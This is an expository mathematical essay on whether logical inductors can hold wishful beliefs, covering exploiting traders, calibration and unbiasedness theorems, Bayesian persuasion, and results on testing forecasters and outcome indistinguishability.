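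The trader can never lose more than its original dollar, because multiplying a positive sum by 0.97 or 1.07 always leaves a positive sum. If the first hundred tosses all landed heads, it would still have about 5 cents. A trader that sold one whole ticket a day would have lost $30 by then, and would lose more in a longer run of heads. On the day of a sale, the coin lands heads in some plausible world, but the trader loses only 3 percent of its wealth there. Its possible losses are therefore limited while its gains can grow without limit, so it exploits the agent.

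The stake has to be small:

| Tickets sold per dollar of wealth | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Wealth after one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 0.97 | × 1.07 | × 1.0379 |
| 1 | × 0.70 | × 1.70 | × 1.19 |
| 2 | × 0.40 | × 2.40 | × 0.96 |

A trader that sells two tickets per dollar of its wealth loses money in the long run, even though each sale makes money on average. To find a stake small enough for the trader's wealth to grow, let the stake λ be the number of tickets sold per dollar, and let g be the average amount by which the agent's price exceeds the frequency of heads. For small x, log(1 + x) is at least x − x², so the logarithm of the trader's wealth grows by at least λg − λ² per toss on average. This is positive whenever λ is less than g. Here g is 0.2, so a stake of 0.1 is safe. If the bias is smaller, the stake must be smaller too, and the trader's wealth grows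 more slowly but still without limit.

The trader must also respond continuously to prices. It can sell nothing when the price is 0.6 or less, its full amount when the price is 0.65 or more, and a proportionate amount in between. If the agent then lowers its price to 0.6, this trader stops selling, but another trader, which sells above 0.55, continues. In the long run, only a price of 0.5 is safe from all such traders and from the corresponding traders that buy when heads is priced too low.

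### The trader need not know the wish

A trader can bet against an agent's wishful beliefs without knowing what the agent wants. Its program needs only a way to list certain sentences and a price above which to sell them. If an efficient program can list the sentences that the agent wants to be true, then one of the efficiently computable traders sells exactly those sentences, even if nobody designed it with the agent in mind.

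Garrabrant and colleagues' construction explicitly includes every efficiently computable trader by going through every pair of a computer program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs the program for the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program returns a valid trading strategy in that time, the pair's trader uses it, and otherwise the trader does nothing that day. One of these traders sells heads above 0.6, another sells tails, and many trade on patterns that don't exist.

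The construction then limits how much the bad traders can lose. For every k and b, it runs a copy of the kth trader with a loss limit of b dollars and divides that copy's trades by 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, so all the copies together can lose at most $2. The trader that bets against the agent's hopes may come very late in the enumeration and start with a tiny share of the money. But its profit has no limit even after this scaling, so the agent must eventually correct its prices or be exploited.

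*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter companion paper, gives the general argument. If an efficient method can find a pattern in logic that the prices don't reflect, a trader can use that method to exploit the market. A wish that raises the prices of a recognisable class of sentences, without making those sentences true more often, creates such a pattern.

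The trader profits from any gap between price and frequency, whether hope or an old brochure caused it. A hope like Clara's leaves no gap, so the trader gains nothing from it.

Whether a class is recognisable depends on how much computing time the traders have. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* describes an inductor built to withstand traders whose running time on day n may be polynomial in f(n), where f can grow much faster than n. If f(n) steps are enough to compute whether the nth sentence on some list is true, this inductor's prices for the list must converge to the truth values. An ordinary logical inductor faces only traders that run in time polynomial in n, so its prices need not converge in this way, and it might keep wishful beliefs about classes of sentences that its traders cannot recognise.

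### Frequencies and calibration

A theorem on pseudorandom frequencies extends the coin example to mathematics. It uses weightings, which are efficiently computable rules that assign each day a number between 0 and 1, such that the numbers add up to infinity. A weighting may depend continuously on the prices so far, and can be thought of as a rule for how much to bet each day. A list of settled sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted proportion of true sentences tends to p under every weighting, so that no weighting picks out sentences that are true more or less often than the rest. The theorem is that if an efficiently computable list is pseudorandom with frequency p, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p.

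For example, let the nth sentence be the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the position of the digit grows so fast with n that nobody can compute the digit in time. Assuming no efficient rule predicts these digits, an agent that wants them to be sevens must still come to price each claim at about 0.1, and keep it there until it learns what the digit is. The process may take a very long time to settle each claim, but the trader can wait because it never has more than one ticket's worth of unsettled bets.

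Garrabrant and colleagues also have a calibration theorem that covers lists in which the frequency of truth is less regular. Suppose that, for some efficiently computable list of settled sentences, the price of the day's sentence lies between 0.69 and 0.71 on infinitely many days. If the proportion of true sentences on those days converges, its limit is between 0.69 and 0.71. If it does not converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often. (The actual theorem gives less weight to days when the price is near either end of the range, to keep the rule continuous.)

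A wishful agent can still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose it considers welcome and unwelcome sentences on alternate days and prices them all at 0.7, when 50 percent of the welcome ones and 90 percent of the unwelcome ones are true. Overall, 70 percent of the sentences are true, which matches its prices, even though it prices the welcome ones 0.2 too high and the unwelcome ones 0.2 too low. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar point about a reasoner who assigns 80 percent to things it is sure of, to raise the fraction of its 80 percent predictions that come true. To detect the wishful thinking, one has to look at the welcome sentences separately.

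### Two theorems about bias

Weightings make it possible to do this. Let tᵢ be 1 if the ith sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and let wᵢ be the weight for day i. The average bias up to day n is

Bₙ = Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where both sums run from day 1 to day n. If the weight is 1 on days with a welcome sentence and 0 on other days, Bₙ is the average amount by which the agent has overpriced its hopes. For the agent just described, Bₙ tends to 0.2.

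A logical inductor cannot behave like this. By the theorem on recurring unbiasedness, Bₙ comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often for every efficiently computable list of settled sentences and every weighting. So if Bₙ converges, it converges to 0. Since the weights may depend on prices, this covers wishes that a trader could identify from how the agent's prices move but not from the sentences alone.

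A limit point is a much weaker requirement than a limit, however. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, and so on. The sentences in a cluster are either all true or all false, depending on whether some very distant digit of π is even. Suppose an agent wants them all to be true and prices every one at 0.7. By its end, each cluster makes up about 90 percent of the list so far, so at least 90 percent of the sentences so far are true at the end of a true cluster, and at most about 10 percent at the end of a false one. If true and false clusters both keep turning up, the proportion of true sentences passes through 70 percent infinitely often, and Bₙ passes through 0 each time. So if every day has weight 1, a permanent price of 0.7 satisfies the theorem, as would any other fixed price between 0.1 and 0.9.

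The theorem on unbiasedness from feedback is stronger but applies only to weightings that select days far enough apart for an efficient program to work out whether one selected sentence was true before the next one comes up. For these weightings, Bₙ must converge to 0. In the cluster example, a trader could choose a sentence from one cluster, wait until it can compute the relevant digit of π, then choose a sentence from a much later cluster. If half of the sentences it chooses are true, the agent's average price for them must tend to 0.5. A more general version of the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies, which needs regular frequencies only on widely spaced days, brings the price of every sentence on the list to 0.5 if the digits are as hard to predict as they seem.

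In the proofs, feedback matters because it tells a trader how its earlier bets turned out before it places the next one. Without feedback, the trader can still profit if the agent's average bias stays above some fixed amount from a certain day on, because any long enough series of bets will then make money. But if the average bias keeps returning to 0, the trader may commit its money just before a long run of wishes comes true. With feedback, the trader always knows how much money it has and can stake a small fraction of it, as in the coin example. It then loses only part of its wealth in a bad run, and its wealth reaches a new high whenever the average bias rises again.

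In pure mathematics, the gaps between the selected days have to be long. If an efficient program could work out by day n + 1 whether the nth sentence was true, another efficient program could do so on day n, since anything polynomial in n + 1 is also polynomial in n. The price would then have to approach 0 or 1, leaving no room for wishful belief.

### Slow answers and fading bias

When sentences are settled slowly, a trader that does not limit its open bets can fail to exploit wishful beliefs. Suppose again that an agent assigns a price of 0.7 to the sentences it hopes are true, and half of them are true, but the process settles the nth sentence only on day 4n. A trader sells one ticket a day. By day 1,000, its first 250 sales have been settled, and it has made an average of about 20 cents on each, or $50 in all. The other 750 sentences are still open. If there is a plausible world in which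 all of them are true, the trader loses 30 cents on each in that world, or $225, for a net loss of $175. By day 10,000, the possible net loss is $1,750. The sales are profitable on average, but the trader's possible losses grow without limit, so it does not exploit the agent.

A patient trader sells a ticket on day 1, waits until day 4 for the answer, sells another, and waits until day 16. It makes only five sales in the first 1,000 days, compared with 1,000 when the answers come the next day. But its possible losses stay small, and if the hopes it sells tickets on come true no more often than the others, its profits grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same method in many of their proofs, where traders track their open bets and scale down new ones so that the total at risk never exceeds a fixed amount.

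Even a patient trader can't exploit a bias that fades too quickly. If the agent overpriced its first hope by 20 cents, its second by 10, its third by 5, and so on, a trader that sold a ticket on every one could expect to gain only 40 cents in total, however long it traded.

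## How long can a wishful belief last, and what does it cost?

A trader can win only a limited amount from an agent whose bias halves with every new hope, or from one whose bias, whatever its size, eventually stops altogether. Exploitation means unlimited gain, so neither agent is exploitable.

### Rewriting the first million days

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem about such cases, which they call closure under finite perturbations. Changing a market's prices on only finitely many days, by any amount, does not affect whether the market is a logical inductor.

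To see why, suppose a trader exploits the original market, and the altered market has the same prices from day N on. The trader might fail to exploit the altered market, because its later orders can depend on early prices. For example, the number of tickets it buys each day might equal the price of some sentence on day 1. If that price changes from 0.2 to 0.9, so does every later purchase.

The proof therefore constructs a new trader that runs the old one's program but replaces every price from before day N with the price in the original market. This requires only a finite table of prices, so the new trader is still efficiently computable. From day N on, it places the same orders at the same prices as the old trader did in the original market. Their holdings differ only because of trades made before day N, and the value of that difference stays below some fixed sum in every plausible world.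 The new trader's losses are therefore still limited and its potential gains still unlimited, so it exploits the altered market. The argument also works in reverse, so correcting an exploitable market's early prices cannot make it unexploitable.

Suppose an agent prices every sentence it would like to be true at 0.99 for a million days, and after that copies the prices of a well-behaved logical inductor. This agent is a logical inductor, and would be one even if it had priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 0 for those million days.

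It follows that no finite record of credences can fail the test. If a logical inductor's first days are overwritten with the record, the result is still a logical inductor. But the same record could also be continued by pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, which makes the market exploitable, so the record alone doesn't show whether the agent passes. By contrast, an agent with credence 1/3 in heads and 1/3 in not-heads fails the test of coherence on the day it has those credences.

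The criterion also doesn't limit how much the agent can lose in the meantime. Over the million days, a trader that sells one ticket a day on a false hope at 99 cents makes $990,000, and one that sells a billion a day makes $990 trillion. Neither exploits the agent, because both gains are finite.

### How fast a hope must fade

A bias can also shrink forever without disappearing. Suppose that from day 2 on, an agent considers one new false hope a day. It prices day n's hope at e(n), and the deductive process refutes that hope the next day. If the agent is a logical inductor, e(n) must tend to 0 by provability induction, but some sequences e(n) that tend to 0 still leave an agent exploitable.

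Consider a trader that starts with $1 and, each day, sells one ticket for every dollar it has. If it has W dollars, it receives e(n)W for the tickets. In a plausible world where the hope is true, it must pay out W, which leaves it with e(n)W, so it never falls below zero. Once the process refutes the hope, the trader keeps everything and has (1 + e(n))W. Its wealth after day n is therefore

(1 + e(2)) × (1 + e(3)) × … × (1 + e(n)).

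This product is at least 1 + S and at most exp(S), where S is the sum e(2) + e(3) + … + e(n). So the trader's wealth grows without limit exactly when the sum of the biases does.

| Price of the hope on day n | Wealth after day 10 | Wealth after day 1,000 | Wealth after day 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | $5.50 | $500.50 | about $500,000 |
| 1/n² | $1.67 | $1.84 | $1.84 |

The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, though slowly, so the trader exploits an agent that prices its hopes at 1/n. If the prices are 1/n² instead, the sum is 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which never reaches 0.65. A bolder trader could sell slightly more tickets, at the risk of losing everything if a single hope came true, but even this trader could at most double its money against these prices. No trader that deals only in these sentences can exploit the agent that sets them.

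In the long run, then, only very faint hopes survive. An agent that prices its hopes at 1/n² on day n gives a new one a credence of one in ten thousand by day 100. But the early prices hardly matter to whether the agent is exploitable. It could price its hopes at 0.9 for the first thousand days and at 1/n² from then on. The trader's wealth would grow by 90 percent a day for a thousand days, to a 279-digit number of dollars, and would then almost stop growing.

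This calculation assumes that the trader cannot offset its risk by trading in other sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that compares the price of a sentence φ with the price of "not not φ", buys the cheaper ticket and sells the more expensive one. The two tickets have the same value in every plausible world, so the trader risks nothing and can trade any quantity. Suppose the agent raises the price of its nth hope by only 1/2ⁿ, but does not raise the price of its double negation. A trader can then gain a dollar every day by trading 2ⁿ pairs of tickets. So an agent can keep a fading wish only if it also adjusts the prices of the sentences linked to it by logical connectives.

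### When the answers come late

Slow answers can let the agent be more wishful without being exploited, because they tie up the trader's money. Suppose the process refutes the nth hope only on day 4n, and the agent's opening price for it is 1/n. A trader that sells on day 4 can't use its money again until day 16, then not until day 64, and so on. It sells at prices of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64, …, so a starting dollar never grows past about $1.36. The same opening prices were exploitable when answers came the next day.

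But a trader may be able to shorten the wait. If the agent keeps the price of the nth hope at 1/n until the refutation, a trader that knows the refutation date can sell tickets on day 4n − 1 and have its money back the next day. It can do this with every hope in turn, so a price of 1/n is exploitable again. If the agent instead drops the price to 0 the day after it first considers the hope, the trader can buy its tickets back for nothing and go on to the next hope.

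Late answers protect the agent if it lowers its hopes gradually. Suppose the price of the nth hope falls in equal steps from 1/n on day n to 0 on day 4n. There are 3n steps, so each is 1/(3n²). The trader does best by moving all its money each day to the hope whose price is about to fall the most. On day m this is the oldest hope still open, with n close to m/4, and its price falls by about 16/(3m²). These daily falls add up to a finite sum, so the trader's wealth is bounded. The same calculation shows that its wealth would be bounded even if the agent started its hopes at 1/√n. On day 10,000 that agent would price a new hope at a cent, while an agent that used 1/n² would price it at a millionth of a cent.

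Traders may also be slow to detect that a sentence has been settled. The process can settle a sentence indirectly, by proving other sentences that together decide it. Checking for this may require searching through more combinations of truth values than an efficient program has time for. In one of their proofs, Garrabrant and colleagues have the trader run each such search for only n steps on day n and treat a bet as open until one of the searches finishes. The trader's money can therefore stay tied up well after the process has settled the bet.

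### An optimist inside the algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor with an algorithm that runs a numbered list of traders through three parts. Tracing the algorithm shows how a wish gets into the prices and how it loses its influence on them.

The budgeter enforces the loss limit of b dollars on each copy of a trader. Every day it calculates how much money the copy has left in each plausible world and how much the day's orders could lose there. If the orders could lose more than the copy has, the budgeter scales them all down by the same factor until the copy could cover the loss in every plausible world. If the original trader has ever been b dollars down in a plausible world, the copy stops trading permanently.

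The trading firm is the supertrader, which divides each copy's orders by 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ and adds up the results. It includes the kth trader only from day k onward, so it combines orders from only finitely many traders on any one day.

The market maker then looks for prices at which the firm cannot profit. One way to adjust the prices is to raise each by the number of tickets the firm would buy at the current prices, or lower it by the number the firm would sell, stopping at $0 or $1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm doesn't trade, except perhaps to buy tickets for a full dollar or sell them for nothing, and it can't profit from either. The market maker finds prices close enough to these that the firm gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars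 on day n in any world.

The firm therefore gains less than a dollar over all time. If one of the traders could exploit the market, the firm would gain without limit, because its other copies can lose at most $2 in total. So none of the traders can exploit the market.

Now suppose trader number 3 is an optimist, which buys one ticket a day, at any price, on whatever the agent would like to be true. Trader number 42 is a sceptic that starts with $1. It sells one ticket per dollar of its wealth when the price is 10 cents or more, none at 5 cents or less, and a proportionate amount in between. From day 50 on, the agent considers one new hope a day. Each hope is false, the process refutes it the next day, and no other trader deals in it.

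At first the optimist's orders outweigh the sceptic's by a factor of 2³⁹. The firm would be a net buyer at any price below $1, so the market maker prices the first hope within a trillionth of a dollar of $1. The agent is therefore almost certain of the first hope, even though it is false.

The process then refutes the hope, and the optimist loses a dollar per ticket. This exhausts its $1-budget copy, which carried half its total weight. A second refutation exhausts the $2 copy and halves the remaining weight, and so on. Meanwhile the sceptic sells worthless tickets for a dollar each, so its wealth doubles every day. After 20 refutations, the optimist's orders have shrunk by a factor of about a million, the sceptic's have grown by the same factor, and the sceptic outweighs the optimist by two to one. The 21st hope is priced at 7.5 cents, where the sceptic sells half its full amount, matching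 what the optimist buys. Later prices drift down towards 5 cents, and would fall further if the list contained sceptics that sell below that.

Within the firm, the sceptic gains what the optimist loses. But anyone who started with a real dollar and used the sceptic's strategy to bet against the agent would have had about a million dollars after 20 days.

The proof also implies an explicit limit on such losses. The firm's total gain stays below $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, so the kth trader's copy with budget b can never be more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars ahead. For trader number 42 with a budget of $1, this is about $26 trillion. Limiting a trader's gain also limits how long a steady bias can last. In the earlier example, an agent priced heads at 0.7 when half of the tosses landed heads, and a trader's wealth grew by 3.79 percent with each pair of tosses. If that trader were number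 42, it would reach its limit after about 1,660 tosses, so the algorithm could not keep the price at 0.7 for longer than that. Each further place down the list would add about 37 tosses.

This guarantee holds at finite times, but only for the published algorithm. Other logical inductors price heads at 0.7 for as many tosses as one likes, because changing prices on finitely many days does not stop a market from being a logical inductor (closure under finite perturbations). Even for the algorithm, the limit may be too high to matter. If the list runs from shorter programs to longer ones, a sceptic whose program takes 100 binary digits might be numbered around 2¹⁰⁰, and the firm would then not consult it for about 10³⁰ days.

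### Why nobody can calculate a deadline

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the possible prices. The market maker's search is slow in any order, because it tries one list of prices after another and checks each one against every combination of truth values for the sentences that the firm trades. For forty sentences, there are about a trillion combinations to check for each list.

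"Logical Induction" describes an expected trade-off for logical inductors between the time needed to compute each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to approach their limits, and leaves measuring it as an open problem. Admitting only faster traders, such as those that need at most some multiple of n² steps on day n, can speed up the computation, but the resulting inductor misses more patterns. It also has no deadline for giving up a wishful belief, since the proof of closure under finite perturbations only adds a fixed table to a trader's program.

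"Logical Induction" proves that no program can calculate in general how long a logical inductor's price for a provable sentence will take to settle within a given margin of $1. If a program could, it would take any sentence and margin and name a day after which the price stays within that margin, provided that the sentence is provable. We could then find out whether a sentence is provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and the other for a margin and a day, later than the one named for that margin, on which the price falls short. If the sentence is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it is not, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below $1, so only the second succeeds. The two searches would therefore determine whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do.

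Suppose an agent hopes that a program will run forever, but the program stops after a very long time. The process will eventually prove that the program stops, and the agent's price for its hope must then fall to 0. But nobody can calculate a date by which hopes of this kind must be gone. An agent without wishes would face the same delay, because the delay comes from the difficulty of the question.

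### A lifetime or a limit

Human lives and computer runs are finite, so the logical induction criterion can't rule out anything a real agent has believed so far. If someone has believed whatever he liked for eighty years, his beliefs may still match the early beliefs of a logical inductor. But this doesn't show that he meets the criterion, because countless exploitable markets start with the same beliefs.

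Garrabrant and colleagues did not propose the criterion as a way to judge finite records. They compare logical inductors to Ray Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference and hope that logical induction will be useful in a similar way. Solomonoff's theory describes an ideal method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. No computer can carry out this method, but its basic recipe of consulting many experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning.

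A wishful agent can still fail the criterion, taken as an ideal, but only because of the rule it uses to set prices. If that rule would overprice a recognisable class of hopes forever, and the answers keep coming in, some trader exploits the market the rule generates, however few days the agent lives to follow it. To apply this to a person, we would have to know what he would go on to believe if he kept thinking and getting answers forever, and his record so far doesn't settle that.

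## Can wishful beliefs survive on questions too hard for the traders?

A trader can exploit an agent's hopes only if it can identify them in polynomial time. The agent may compute for much longer, as Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does, so it may know things that no trader can work out, including which sentences it wants to be true.

### What a trader gets for nothing

A trader can act on the agent's prices even if it could not have computed them within its time limit. Its order for day n is a formula that combines past and present prices using addition, multiplication and a few other continuous operations. The trader only has to write the formula in time. The market then fills in the prices, however long they took to calculate.

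Suppose an agent considers a list of sentences of which half are true, and no fast method picks out the true ones. The agent wants some of the sentences to be true, and no trader has nearly enough time to work out which ones. The agent prices the sentences it hopes for at 0.6 and the others at 0.5. A trader that sells whenever the price is above 0.55 will sell tickets on all the hoped-for sentences, without knowing what they have in common. Half of those sentences turn out to be true, so the trader gains 10 cents a ticket on average. The same trader would still find every overpriced ticket if the agent raised all its prices to 0.6, or raised them on days chosen by an extremely complicated rule.

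The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies allows weightings that depend on prices, so if a list is pseudorandom even to someone who can see the agent's prices, no pattern of overpricing can last. The theorem does not apply if the prices carry information about which sentences are true.

### The same price for good news and bad

An agent can avoid being exploited by this trader if it gives the same price to sentences that deserve less confidence and sentences that deserve more. Suppose it considers one sentence a day. Half of the sentences are welcome, meaning that the agent would win a prize if they were true, and half are unwelcome, meaning that it would lose one. A second computation, which takes about 2ⁿ steps on day n, determines whether that day's sentence is welcome. Only 30% of the welcome sentences are true, compared with 70% of the unwelcome ones, but the agent prices all of them at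 0.5.

Like the earlier agent that priced everything at 0.7, this one is calibrated overall but wishful in the error sense. It overprices good news by 0.2 and underprices bad news by the same amount.

A bettor who could tell welcome sentences from unwelcome ones would gain 20 cents a ticket on average by selling tickets on the welcome ones and buying tickets on the unwelcome ones. But suppose no method fast enough for a trader can identify the welcome sentences, or the true sentences of either kind, better than guessing would. Then any selection a trader makes will contain both kinds in about equal numbers. Half of the selected sentences will be true, and the trader will gain nothing on average.

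In this case the criterion requires the wishful error. If the agent's prices don't help traders tell the sentences apart, the list is pseudorandom with frequency 0.5, and a logical inductor's prices for it must tend to 0.5. An inductor built to withstand stronger traders might price the two kinds of sentence at 0.3 and 0.7, but then anyone could tell them apart by their prices.

The agent is not wishful in the dependence sense, because it would still price every sentence at 0.5 if the prizes and penalties were swapped. It would then be too pessimistic about good news. The agent may even have done the second computation and know which sentences it hopes are true, but the criterion does not require it to use that knowledge in setting its prices, because no trader has it.

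### Blurring the answer

An agent might also leave knowledge unused because of what it wants. A two-person case in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011) shows how much hope this could produce. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both start with credence 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if her credence reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result truthfully. If the investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones.

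Of ten typical defendants, three are guilty and seven are innocent. The investigation implicates all three guilty defendants and three of the innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works, so her credence in guilt is 0.5 for each of these six, which is just enough to convict. She is certain that the other four are innocent. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that 70 percent are innocent, and she has reasoned correctly.

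Now suppose one agent has both roles. The process that sets its prices has time to work out which sentences are true, but the traders do not. Only 30 percent of the sentences are true. The agent wants them all to be true, and it wants its credence to be at least 0.5 as often as possible. It prices every true sentence and three in seven false ones at 0.5, and the rest at 0. Half of the sentences priced at 0.5 are true, and none of those priced at 0 are, so the agent is calibrated at both prices, and a trader that knows only the prices makes no money on average.

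The agent's mean credence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which equals the proportion of true sentences, as conservation of expected evidence requires. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayesian rationality imposes no other restriction, so any distribution of credences with this mean can result from some investigation. The stronger the agent's hopes are, therefore, the fewer it can have. With a base rate of 0.3, it can have credence c in at most 0.3/c of all cases, which is 60 percent for a credence of 0.5 and a third for a credence of 0.9.

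Blurring cannot change the mean credence, so an agent whose pleasure is proportional to its credence gains nothing from it. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, if each extra bit of credence adds less pleasure than the last, the best policy is to reveal nothing, which here means assigning everything a credence of 0.3. If each extra bit adds more than the last, the best policy is to reveal everything. Blurring helps when there is a threshold, such as the judge's 0.5 or the credence at which an agent would start to celebrate.

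These credences are wishful in the dependence sense but not in the error sense. An agent that knew the same facts and wanted its credences to stay below 0.5 could assign every sentence a credence of 0.3.

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) applies the same reasoning to an expert who makes repeated forecasts and must pass a calibration test. She knows the process that generates the outcomes, so she could pass by forecasting truthfully, but other strategies may also pass and serve her better. If the process is stationary and ergodic (roughly, its long-run frequencies are stable), finding her best strategy reduces to solving a single persuasion problem like the prosecutor's.

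The blurring agent illustrates what calibration permits, but it does not prove that a logical inductor could set its prices this way. A logical inductor must also withstand traders that combine these sentences with others, including sentences about its own prices. The rule that picks out three in every seven false sentences would have to look random to all these traders.

### When the price gives the answer away

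An agent that uses its knowledge in a slightly different way becomes exploitable. Sam Eisenstat asked whether the average of two logical inductors is always a logical inductor. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* shows that it isn't, by averaging an ordinary inductor with the one mentioned earlier that withstands stronger traders. On a list of sentences where the stronger inductor's prices converge to the truth and the ordinary one's stay near 1/2, the average is near 3/4 for true sentences and near 1/4 for false ones.

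An ordinary trader can exploit this average. It buys a ticket when the price is near 3/4 or sells one when the price is near 1/4, waits for the answer, and starts again. Eventually every ticket it buys is on a true sentence and every ticket it sells is on a false one, so it gains about 25 cents each time. It can tell from the price whether a sentence is true, so it never has to work that out itself.

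An agent that compromised between what it knew and what it would have believed in ignorance would have the same problem. If 30 percent of the sentences are true and the agent knows which, it could set its prices in any of these ways:

| Use of the answer | Price if true | Price if false | Mean price | Can a trader profit from the price alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | No |
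| Use it fully | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | No |
| Blur it | 0.50 | 0.50 for three in seven, 0 for the rest | 0.30 | No |
| Go halfway from 0.30 to the answer | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Yes |

All four policies obey conservation of expected evidence. But a trader can buy every ticket the halfway agent prices at 65 cents and gain 35 cents on each. An agent that only softened bad news would be exploitable too. If it priced tickets on true sentences at $1 and on false ones at 20 cents, a trader could sell it every 20-cent ticket and keep the 20 cents. To keep a price of 50 cents on false sentences it hopes are true without being exploitable, an agent has to give the same price to an equal number of true sentences it could have been certain of.

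### Stronger traders on rarer days

The time limit on traders rises from day to day, so a question that is too hard for them today may be easy later. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* shows that, as a result, any logical inductor contains one that even exponential-time traders can't exploit. To get it, we keep only the prices on days 2^(2ⁿ) (4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion, and so on), renumber these days 1, 2, 3, …, and do the same for the deductive process.

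To see why, suppose an exponential-time trader exploited the renumbered market. On day n it would need at most c × 2^(nᶜ) steps, for some constant c. That day is day 2^(2ⁿ) of the original market, and for large n this number is far greater than the number of steps needed. An ordinary trader would therefore have time to run the same strategy on those days and do nothing on the others. It would then exploit the original market, which is impossible.

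In the example of the prizes, computing whether the nth sentence is welcome takes 2ⁿ steps, so a trader cannot do it on day n but can by day 2ⁿ. If the sentence is still open by then and its truth is still unpredictable in other respects, the agent's price must be close to 0.3 for a welcome sentence and 0.7 for one that is not. These average 0.5, so the change is consistent with the earlier price. Likewise, an agent that blurs its answers must move its price for a sentence close to 0 or 1 by the time traders can compute whether the sentence is true.

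So if a sentence is settled, the time limit doesn't protect a hope about it forever. But the agent considers a new sentence every day, and its newest hopes can always be about sentences too hard for that day's traders.

The converse of the theorem is false. An agent can withstand exponential-time traders on days 4, 16, 256 and so on while pricing sentences arbitrarily on the days between, and its prices over all days need not converge. Checking the agent only on the first set of days could miss any amount of wishful thinking.

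### Passing a test without knowing anything

Economists have studied the similar problem of how to tell from a weather forecaster's record whether she knows anything about the weather. In 1998, Foster and Vohra described a randomised forecasting method that uses no meteorology but is calibrated with high probability on every possible sequence of wet and dry days. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the same problem affects other tests. If a forecaster who announces the true probabilities can be relied on to pass a test, then someone who knows nothing about the outcomes also has a way to pass it on every sequence of outcomes.

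His proof applies a minimax theorem to what we can think of as a game between nature and the forecaster. If the forecaster knew the probabilities with which nature chooses outcomes, she could pass the test by announcing them, so she has a good reply to each of nature's strategies. The theorem then implies that she has a single randomised strategy that is good against all of them. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm similarly finds prices that withstand the traders without first determining which sentences are true.

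Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, replied that such a strategy might take an impractical amount of computing. They imagine a sequence of outcomes that spells out a large number followed by its prime factors. Their test fails a forecaster who, given the number, assigned too low a probability to the correct factors. The factors are quick to check by multiplying them and confirming that they are prime. A forecaster who announces the true probabilities will rarely fail, because factors she calls improbable will rarely appear. But a forecaster who could pass on every sequence could also factor any number, by drawing guesses from her own forecasts until one worked, and many codes depend on nobody being able to do this quickly.

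To pass a second, harder test without knowledge, a forecaster would have to solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Fortnow and Vohra also prove that for any limit on forecasters' running time, there is a somewhat slower test that all of them eventually fail in some world. They do this by choosing outcomes to which a forecaster gives a probability of at most 1/2. After ten such outcomes, she has given the whole sequence a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. They conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting.

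Traders cannot run the factoring test against a logical inductor, because they have to bet before the factors appear. If they cannot factor the number either, they cannot exploit an agent that knows nothing about the factors, even though it fails the test. The hopes about prizes are similar. Once the record shows which sentences were welcome and which were true, anyone can see that only 30 percent of the hopes came true, but this doesn't help a trader recognise the next hope. Failing the factoring test would not show that an agent was wishful, because an agent without desires would also fail if it was short of time.

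Economists have tried to avoid Sandroni's result by asking the forecaster for more than a record. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, found that some tests can screen out ignorant forecasters, but only if they use predictions conditional on data that have not yet arrived. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, consider a tester who pays for a theory according to how well it performs. They argue that this can separate experts from non-experts if the experts can gather more information.

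### Auditors who can read the code

A newer standard for predictions makes the abilities of the auditor explicit. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives a patient's file together with an outcome. The outcome is either what really happened or the result of tossing a coin weighted by the program's prediction. The program passes if, for every auditor A in a given class,

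|Pr(A accepts a real outcome) − Pr(A accepts a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small fixed tolerance.

Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient auditor can tell which are which. A program that predicts 0.5 for everyone then passes the audit, although it is wrong about every patient. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be incorrect in a way that no efficient inspection will detect. The agent that priced welcome and unwelcome sentences alike is a milder case, with true frequencies of 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0 and 1.

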